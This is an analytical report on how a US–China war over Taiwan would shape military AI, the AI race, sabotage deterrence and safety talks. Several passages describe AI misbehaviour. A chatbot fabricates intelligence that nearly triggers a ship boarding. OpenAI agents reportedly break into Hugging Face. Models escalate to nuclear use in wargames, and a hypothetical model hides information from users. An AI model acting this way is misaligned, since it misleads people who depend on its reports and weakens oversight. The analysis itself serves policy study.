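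In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). In a war over Taiwan, Beijing might suspect that Mythos had caused any serious network failure, even an accidental one.

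### Automation bias and the Patriot missile

Militaries often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. That promise offers less protection if the person simply accepts the system's output. People may do this because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence.

The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot air defense battery picked it up on radar. The battery's computer classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, didn't get through, and the battery had poor communications with other units that could have corrected the mistake. The Patriot crew had about a minute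 to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Army then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so they wouldn't fire by themselves. On April 2 another Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers brought to ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. The apparent missile was a false track, and the Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

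The crews had some reason to trust the system, which also intercepted nearly all of the Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged in that war. But the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot operated too automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

A human check adds little if the reviewer has only the same information as the machine. The reviewers at Minab had much the same problem as the Patriot crews. According to Semafor, someone with the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the school was a military site unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones.

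Such comparisons take time, and a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work equally, each would have about half an hour per target, though planners had presumably chosen many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

### Language models in simulated crises

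Researchers have tested what language models do in simulated crises, but there is no public record of a leader starting or widening a war because a model recommended it.

In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each of three starting situations. Most of the models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and unpredictable. The results matter mainly as history, because all five models are now obsolete and the most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

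*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

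| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes or went further | Games in which its actions reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game replaced its already extreme move with a more violent one. The game sometimes did this to imitate accidents and unauthorized actions. No model ever made a concession, even a small one. Nuclear moves led the opponent to back down only 25% of the time.

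GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A safety test without time pressure would have made it look much more restrained than it was.

These results are a weak basis for a forecast, partly because they come from only twenty-one games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and the models may have been playing those characters.

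A larger test in August had much less alarming results, though it was not a direct replication. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions about 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country the model was advising and the framing of the situation, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, and most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, 1.9% of the time.

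The experiments' results differ partly because they counted nuclear use differently. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a nuclear strike on any turn counted. If a model had an independent 1.9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one in about 26% of 16-turn games. That is still far below the rates in the table, so the pressure of a continuing contest and the differences in models and prompts probably mattered too.

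The models' inconsistency may be the more useful finding for a military. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness. They also had no correct answers to grade against, so the figure doesn't measure how often the advice was bad. But an officer who asked a model once during a crisis would get a confident answer and might not learn that asking again could produce a different one.

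### Why Taiwan would be a harder test

American forces controlled much of the sky over Iran early in the war and could choose when to strike. In a war over Taiwan, they would face an opponent with modern electronic warfare, skilled hackers and its own AI industry.

Jamming would cut drones and ships off from their operators and from the data centers that run the largest models. The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists summarized in 2012, listed degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure. A drone that has to wait for permission to attack is useless once it loses contact, so commanders would be tempted to let it choose its own targets when its information was worst.

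China could also feed the models false data. Suppose a system searches 10,000 objects, 100 of which are missile launchers. It flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, so it produces 90 correct alerts and 99 false alarms, and 48% of its alerts are correct. If China then adds 300 good decoys and the system flags 90% of them, there are 270 more false alarms. The system still finds 90 launchers, but only 20% of its 459 alerts are correct.

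The PLA could improve such decoys by testing them on the American models that anyone can use. Simpler deception also works. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting found fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged.

A model would also have few past examples to learn from. Nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a large naval war against each other, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. The model would have to rely on exercises, wargames and speculative articles.

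Finally, militaries would have only minutes to make some decisions. A ballistic missile can reach Taiwan from the Chinese mainland in less than ten minutes, so air defense crews would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003. Models might identify targets more easily at sea, because a destroyer in open water is simpler to identify than a building in a city and has fewer civilians around it. But China would probably also use civilian ferries and fishing boats, so a model would have trouble telling military ships from civilian ones.

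### US and Chinese rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updated the 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself after a person activates it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

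The directive also calls for realistic testing. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the weapons reach troops. But the deputy defense secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, which a war over Taiwan would almost certainly create.

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordering annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) worried that a faster process would shorten testing and weaken human judgment. The update was due in early September and, according to Just Security, was still pending in late July.

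The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026), so it is hard to judge how much protection the directive gives. Its definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves a large gap, because it excludes systems such as Maven that propose targets for people to approve, even if the people approve nearly everything. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring many more uses of frontier models under review.

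Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organizing for more autonomous warfare. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for planning it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

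China has supported banning some autonomous weapons at UN meetings, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2022 proposal would ban only weapons that are lethal, operate without any human control, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and still build nearly any autonomous weapon it found useful. China is also one of seven nuclear-armed states that have said humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A leader could keep that promise and still rely on a model's account of what the enemy is doing. (A later section covers what Trump and Xi have jointly said about human involvement.)

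### Could well-tested AI reduce mistakes?

People make terrible mistakes in war without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's own computer data showed the plane climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending as if to attack. A system that flagged the contradiction might have saved those people.

AI might also have prevented the Minab strike. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person. Software can do this for every target on a list, which a small team of analysts can't, and it doesn't get tired or frightened.

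The argument is good when applied to tools designed to find reasons not to strike, but weaker for AI in targeting as a whole. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster.

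A more accurate system can still cause more deaths if it leads to many more strikes. Suppose planners working by hand strike 1,000 targets and get 2% wrong, which is 20 mistakes. If AI cuts the error rate to 1% but the military strikes 5,000 targets, it makes 50 mistakes. The extra strikes might still save lives if they ended the war sooner, but they didn't in Iran, where the war was still going on in November even though American commanders had reportedly struck most of the targets on their list by July.

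A military can test a map-checking tool in peacetime on thousands of sites whose use it already knows, but it can't do the same for a model that advises on whether China is about to use a nuclear weapon. In a Taiwan war, the case for using AI would therefore be strongest for checks that reduce civilian harm and much weaker for advising leaders. But wartime pressure would probably favor tools that find targets faster over tools that take targets off the list.

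### Correcting a model the military depends on

Once a model is part of daily operations, a military may keep using it despite known faults. The dispute over Anthropic's contract is the clearest evidence. Before the government broke with Anthropic, a Pentagon official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now," according to the American Security Project. The Iran war began the day after Trump banned Anthropic's products, and the military, which still had time to phase them out, reportedly used Claude in the war. The NSA kept using Mythos despite the ban. If the government found it this hard to drop a supplier it had publicly called a security risk, it would probably find it even harder to drop a model over an occasional fault.

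Corrections would be slow even if everyone wanted them. Anthropic can't alter a model it has delivered, so it would have to get the Pentagon to install a new version. Staff would then need to test it with the software it works with and learn its new weaknesses. Commanders might reasonably decide that keeping a model with a known 5% error rate was safer than switching mid-battle. They would also have a reason to keep the fault secret, since China could exploit it.

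Alignment problems would be especially hard to correct once the military depended on a model. Suppose researchers find signs that a model sometimes hides information from its users, but its targeting results look excellent. The evidence would be uncertain and technical, and the officers who relied on the model would have strong reasons to doubt it.

Armed forces could reduce their dependence on an AI model before a war by holding regular exercises without it, keeping a second supplier's model ready, and agreeing which faults would restrict the main model to less dangerous tasks. The second model would need its own chips, which a shortage would make expensive, and officers would probably resent practicing slower methods they hoped never to use.

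Withdrawing a model wouldn't correct the errors it had already made. A model that sorts intelligence may write thousands of entries into the databases that analysts and later models use. At Minab, the fatal error was a database entry that had gone uncorrected for years. To find a withdrawn model's errors, analysts would need a record of which entries it had written.

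## How open hostility would change the US–China race

A war would also affect how much risk each country takes to build very powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple mathematical game. The model separates how far ahead one side is from how badly each side wants to stop the other from winning, and a war over Taiwan could change both.

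### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number that stands for its talent, chips and ideas, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

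A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with an AI that works, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team thinks a rival's success is than its own. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and one has a lead of Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the trailing team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). So it will overtake when

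s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ / e

The leader therefore loses if it chooses a safety level above Δ/e, so it picks Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. This matches the paper's result for public capabilities.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The trailing team expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it waits or overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the trailing team would expect 0.4 from waiting and 0.5 from overtaking, so it would have a reason to overtake.

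| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Enmity doubles | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Enmity doubles and the lead halves | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |
| Enmity doubles and the lead grows by half | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Enmity and the lead both double | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

The inputs are invented, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but the ratio of lead to enmity is useful. If a war doubled enmity, the leader would need twice the lead to be as careful as before.

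### What a war would change in the model

Enmity would almost certainly rise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a fear among foreign governments that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival, which it calls "trampling." American promises not to do this would be hard to believe while American missiles were sinking Chinese ships. In the two-team game, though, raising enmity above 1 does no further damage, because a trailing team with an enmity of 1 will already drop every precaution if that lets it win.

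The American lead could widen or narrow. It might widen partly because Chinese labs learn a lot from American models. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hide where requests come from, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. In a war, American labs would probably demand proof of identity from customers and block the resellers. If the agencies are right about how much Chinese labs depend on distillation, these measures could slow them considerably.

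Secrecy would change what each side knows. Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for three levels of information. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
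| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A war would move the two countries from something like the bottom row toward the middle one. At high enmity, this move makes no difference to the risk in this table, and if capabilities range from 0 to 2, it cuts the risk from 42% to 33%. But the teams in the game know the true range of their rivals' capabilities, while real governments have to guess. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. The United States sped up its own program partly because of this mistake. A government at war would be even more likely to assume the worst.

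More competitors generally make the game more dangerous. With public capabilities and an enmity of 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. A government that merged its labs could therefore offset some of the risk added by rising enmity. Without a merger, an American lab's closest rival might be another American lab, so its lead over China would give it little freedom to slow down.

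A chip shortage could also increase how much labs give up for safety. In the game, the size of a lead is relative to what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If monitoring and testing use chips that a lab can't replace, the lab gains more by dropping them, so the same advantage in talent or ideas amounts to a smaller lead.

### Would either side have a lead to spend on safety?

A lab that finds a serious fault in its best model can stop to fix it only if its rivals are far enough behind. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* (2026) argues that a war over Taiwan could take this option away. If China caught up in compute by cutting off America's supply from Taiwan, neither country's leading lab would have "a lead to burn" when its AI turned out to be misaligned.

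The argument is sound if China catches up, but China probably wouldn't catch up in the first couple of years. On the earlier estimates, the United States would still have about six times China's compute after two years of war. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reaches a gloomier result partly because it assumes that the leading Chinese lab's compute keeps growing about fivefold a year during the war. Huawei's output couldn't support that growth.

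Even with that assumption, the American lab keeps its lead in one version of the simulation, where progress depends on the square root of compute and China steals nothing. If China steals an advanced American model, the lead shrinks to eight months for an invasion in November 2026 and to three months for one in March 2026. Those dates have passed, but the comparison suggests that a lab's lead depends at least as much on protecting its weights as on getting new chips.

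A chip shortage might even give the leader more time. Suppose the leading American lab has four times the effective compute of its Chinese rival, and each lab's effective compute normally grows fivefold a year, 2.5-fold from chips and twofold from software. The Chinese lab is about ten months behind. If a blockade stops the growth in chips for both, so that only software improves, the same fourfold gap puts the Chinese lab two years behind. The American lab could spend a year on safety and still be ahead.

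A government with a bigger lead might not use it to be safer. The leader in the game always does, because it gains nothing from winning by more, but a government at war might prefer to win by as much as possible.

### Where the model is too simple

The race in this game depends on there being a single winner. If coming second meant having slightly worse software for a few years, nobody would have much reason to risk a disaster over it. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that to dominate its rivals permanently, a country would have to reduce the harm it could expect from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which would take several difficult technical advances. China could lose the AI race and still have nuclear missiles, which is a good reason to think real enmity should be below 1, though this only helps if leaders find it convincing during a war.

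Each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas real labs choose again with every training run and release, so they can respond to a near miss or to a rival's restraint. And precautions don't always slow a lab down. Some of the alignment experiments described earlier used almost no compute, and a military needs models that its own staff can trust.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a trailing team's restraint lets the leader be more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) drops this assumption, so waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. It contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where the prize that would justify a first strike is

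V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. If π is 0.5 and I is 10, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 120 to 1,020. Fear of retaliation therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In that paper's model of an AI race, D drops out of the equation, so expecting a worse disaster would not make a government more willing to wait.

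The two papers disagree about how a rival responds when a country slows its AI development. If the rival slows down too, everyone is safer. In a war, neither government could easily check that the other had slowed down, and each would have reason to doubt it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That seems possible if both governments fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other, but a war would make them fear each other more.

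### Whether governments would see a race at all

The game also assumes that the players know they are in a race. If a war started before Chinese or American leaders took very powerful AI seriously, they might treat AI as one military tool among many and argue about ships and missiles rather than superintelligence. Enmity would be high, but neither government would be trying to win an AI race, and the labs would mostly compete for customers and contracts as before.

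This could change quickly through securitization, in which leaders come to treat an issue as a matter of national survival, making secrecy and emergency measures easier to justify. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that securitization during a war would go badly, with attacks on fabs and data centers, assassinations, and hardly any coordination on AI. An official who suggested waiting for a safety test could then seem to be helping the enemy.

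Securitization would probably improve the security of model weights, and a president who thought AI could threaten the country's survival might also take seriously the risk of losing control of it. But in wartime China would be the visible threat, and officials would find it easier to get money and attention for countering China than for preventing a loss of control.

By late 2026, governments also seemed less likely to overlook AI. Washington had already pulled two models off the market, and the head of the NSA was deciding which new ones counted as dangerously good at hacking. A war would therefore probably push governments to treat AI even more as a national security matter, even if it had started for reasons unrelated to AI.

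### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think rival governments could prevent a race by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no country would expect such a bid to succeed.

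The sabotage would escalate in steps, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states can already carry out such sabotage, because frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, many labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They see the threat of sabotage as a route to inspections and agreements, since states are unlikely to accept limits that nobody can enforce.

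Critics have raised several problems:

- **Seeing the line.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from an AI safety institute, argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. A recursion might also take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that vague threats have deterred cyberattacks on the American power grid.
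- **Knowing who did it.** Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that victims could identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it, because the project fails either way.
- **Hardened projects.** If labs became very hard to hack or sabotage, *Against racing to AGI* warns, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.
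- **Nothing to lose.** Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues point out that a country that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going.

The last objection seems the most serious. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to a government, and its rival has a 90% chance of stopping it. If sabotage destroys only the project, continuing is worth 10 on average and giving up is worth 0, so the government continues. If sabotage also does 20 in other damage, such as wrecking a power grid, continuing is worth 10 − 18 = −8, and the extra damage makes the government give up.

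### What war does to the threat

Once the two countries are fighting, much of that extra damage may come anyway. If China attacks the American power grid as part of the war, the United States can't avoid those attacks by giving up its AI project. In the example, giving up then means a loss of 18 and continuing means a loss of only 8, so deterrence fails even though sabotage still works as well as before.

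War would also make sabotage useless as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could use a limited attack to warn a rival that it had crossed a line. During a war, the same attack on a lab would look like one more in a long series, and the lab's government might not recognize it as a warning.

China might also have used up its best threat at the start of the war. Stratechery argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unbeatable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. While the fabs are standing, that threat gives Washington a reason not to push China too far. If they are destroyed in the first week, China has nothing comparable left to threaten.

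Deterrence can persist during a war. In the Korean War, the United States mostly left air bases in Manchuria alone, and communist aircraft didn't bomb American bases in Japan. Washington and Beijing might reach a similar unspoken understanding not to attack data centers on each other's territory, because both have nuclear weapons and a lot to lose. But such a limit is easiest to keep when it is obvious, and hacking makes it easy to break secretly.

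In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force, which was still limited at the time. About five months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The two situations differ in many ways, but the comparison is now less reassuring.

### Data centers in the Iran war

That war brought the first physical attacks on public cloud data centers, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (RUSI, 2026). Amazon's statements, quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), confirm the most important cases. Other evidence comes from *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (The New Arab, 2026), *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026), and a Georgia Tech chronology.

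| Date in 2026 | Target | Attacker | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 | Two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Iran | Amazon confirmed direct hits in the UAE and damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain |
| March 11 | A data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran | Apparently the United States or Israel | Press report, via Georgia Tech |
| April 1 | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran | Press report, via Georgia Tech |
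| April 2 | Oracle in Dubai | Iran | Claim by Iranian state media, via Georgia Tech |
| April 6 | Sharif University's data center in Tehran | The United States and Israel | Iranian state media, via The New Arab |
| July 21 | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran | Claimed by Iran, according to Goldman. Amazon declined to comment |

In September Amazon admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. The attacks in Bahrain had hit several zones, more than Amazon's backup system was designed to withstand.

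None of this had much effect on frontier AI. Epoch AI described the Amazon and Oracle sites as non-AI data centers. The Sharif site reportedly supported Iran's national AI platform, but Iran isn't a leading AI developer. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI data center under construction for OpenAI.

Iran said it struck Amazon in July because the company provides cloud services to American military intelligence. RUSI notes that a data center with both civilian and military users can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians, but that an attacker usually can't tell which building holds the military work. If Washington moved military computing onto commercial chips during a chip shortage in a war over Taiwan, China could argue that nearly any large American data center was a lawful target.

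### Attacks on American and Chinese data centers

Most frontier data centers are in the United States, far beyond the range of cheap drones launched from China. A long-range missile could reach them, but American officials might mistake it for a nuclear attack. Chinese agents inside the United States would be a more likely threat. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and hit bombers thousands of kilometers from the front. A data center is a much bigger target than a bomber, and it depends on electrical transformers that can take years to replace.

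*AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that attackers will also use hacking and supply chains, and stir up local anger about data centers and the power and water projects they need. Stirring up local anger is slow but carries little risk of nuclear war.

The United States would also face the question of whether it could bomb data centers on the Chinese mainland without starting a nuclear war. Nobody knows the answer, so it would probably rely on hacking at first.

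Equal losses of chips would hurt China more. If each side destroyed chips worth 5% of the world total, the American lead in compute would rise from about 7 to 1 to about 13 to 1. This gives China a reason not to start an even exchange of attacks on data centers. But if China had already fallen far behind, it might care more about slowing the American project than about the compute ratio.

If a data center is damaged, others can usually take over its customers. A large training run is harder to move, though a lab that keeps copies of its work elsewhere would lose time but not the model.

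### Stolen weights and hidden sabotage

Theft would become more tempting in a war because China would be losing its other ways to catch up. Distillation requires continued access to American models, whereas China could run stolen weights without it. Stolen weights include abilities that users of the public version might not be able to access. They are also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single drive, and a thief could copy it over a network in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second.

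No theft of frontier weights during the Iran war is publicly known, and the September advisory concerned distillation. But a theft could stay secret for a long time because the owner would still have its copy. In the race model, the lead would fall almost to zero on the day of the theft, and the leader's safety would fall almost to zero once the leader found out. The United States could then use its larger stock of chips to rebuild its lead, unless the stolen model was already good enough to do AI research by itself.

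Sabotage could slow both countries down, and a commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* expects attacks on power grids to delay dangerous AI significantly. The effect on safety would depend on what the saboteurs attacked. Cutting the power to a training run delays the lab, but tampering with its training data or monitoring could produce a model that is just as capable and less safe, which the lab might release without knowing about the tampering.

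War could also make it hard to tell sabotage from an AI acting on its own. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could treat the break-in as an accident at an American company. If a Chinese model broke into an American network during a war, Washington would probably assume that Beijing had ordered it. Beijing might not know how it had happened, and Washington would be unlikely to believe Beijing if it said so.

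## US–China safety talks and scientific contact in a war

Washington and Beijing spent much of 2026 setting up ways to talk about dangerous AI. A war over Taiwan would probably end most of these contacts within days. How much the world would lose depends on what the two governments have promised each other, and so far they have not promised very much.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest promise the two countries have made about AI, but neither can check whether the other keeps it.

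Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first round in September as part of wider trade talks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had noted in May that talks on AI were moving from diplomats and science officials to trade negotiators, who met more often.

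At their Washington summit a few days later, the leaders created what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's term for any AI). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use this term. But the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) still refers to AI. Both governments committed to exchanging views on risks and benefits, holding another round around November, and setting up a communication channel for AI incidents.

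The incident channel is potentially the most useful part but also the least finished. Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the two sides hadn't settled who decides what counts as such a threat, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

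Huxiu also relays a CNN report of a near miss during the Iran war in the spring of 2026. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and realized it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. CNN published the story two days before the September talks, and Huxiu suspects a connection, though neither government has confirmed one. An incident channel might not have prevented a boarding, because the Americans believed the report, but it could have helped them explain the mistake afterward.

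Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, expected them to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government seems to want the talks to limit AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." China's foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and complained of "fear-mongering," according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.

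The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Tserkovny's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that they were still negotiating it in mid-November and that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks. Meanwhile, officers from both sides met in Shanghai on November 18–20 under an older agreement on safety at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

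The newest understanding, reached at the Shenzhen summit in November, concerns military AI. It is known mainly from Bessent, who has described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because a general could order an attack and then let drones choose every target without violating it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

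### Contact between scientists

Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between people from rival countries, often scientists, that may inform governments. The best-known series on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The agreement is not binding, but it means some senior scientists in both countries already agree on what a dangerous incident would look like.

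Scientists from the two countries also write papers together. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* about managing extreme risks from AI with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Many more contacts are informal. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Some of them have former classmates at Chinese labs and can ask them whether a result is real or a rumor is plausible.

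### Which contacts would survive

| Kind of contact | Chance of surviving a war | What would probably happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency lines | Fairly good | The equipment keeps working, but one side may not answer |
| Official talks | Poor | Both governments cancel meetings, perhaps for years |
| Track 2 | Poor at first, better later | A few people meet in neutral countries with their governments' permission |
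| Open publication | Good for ordinary research, poor for frontier work | Old papers stay online, and labs withhold sensitive new ones |

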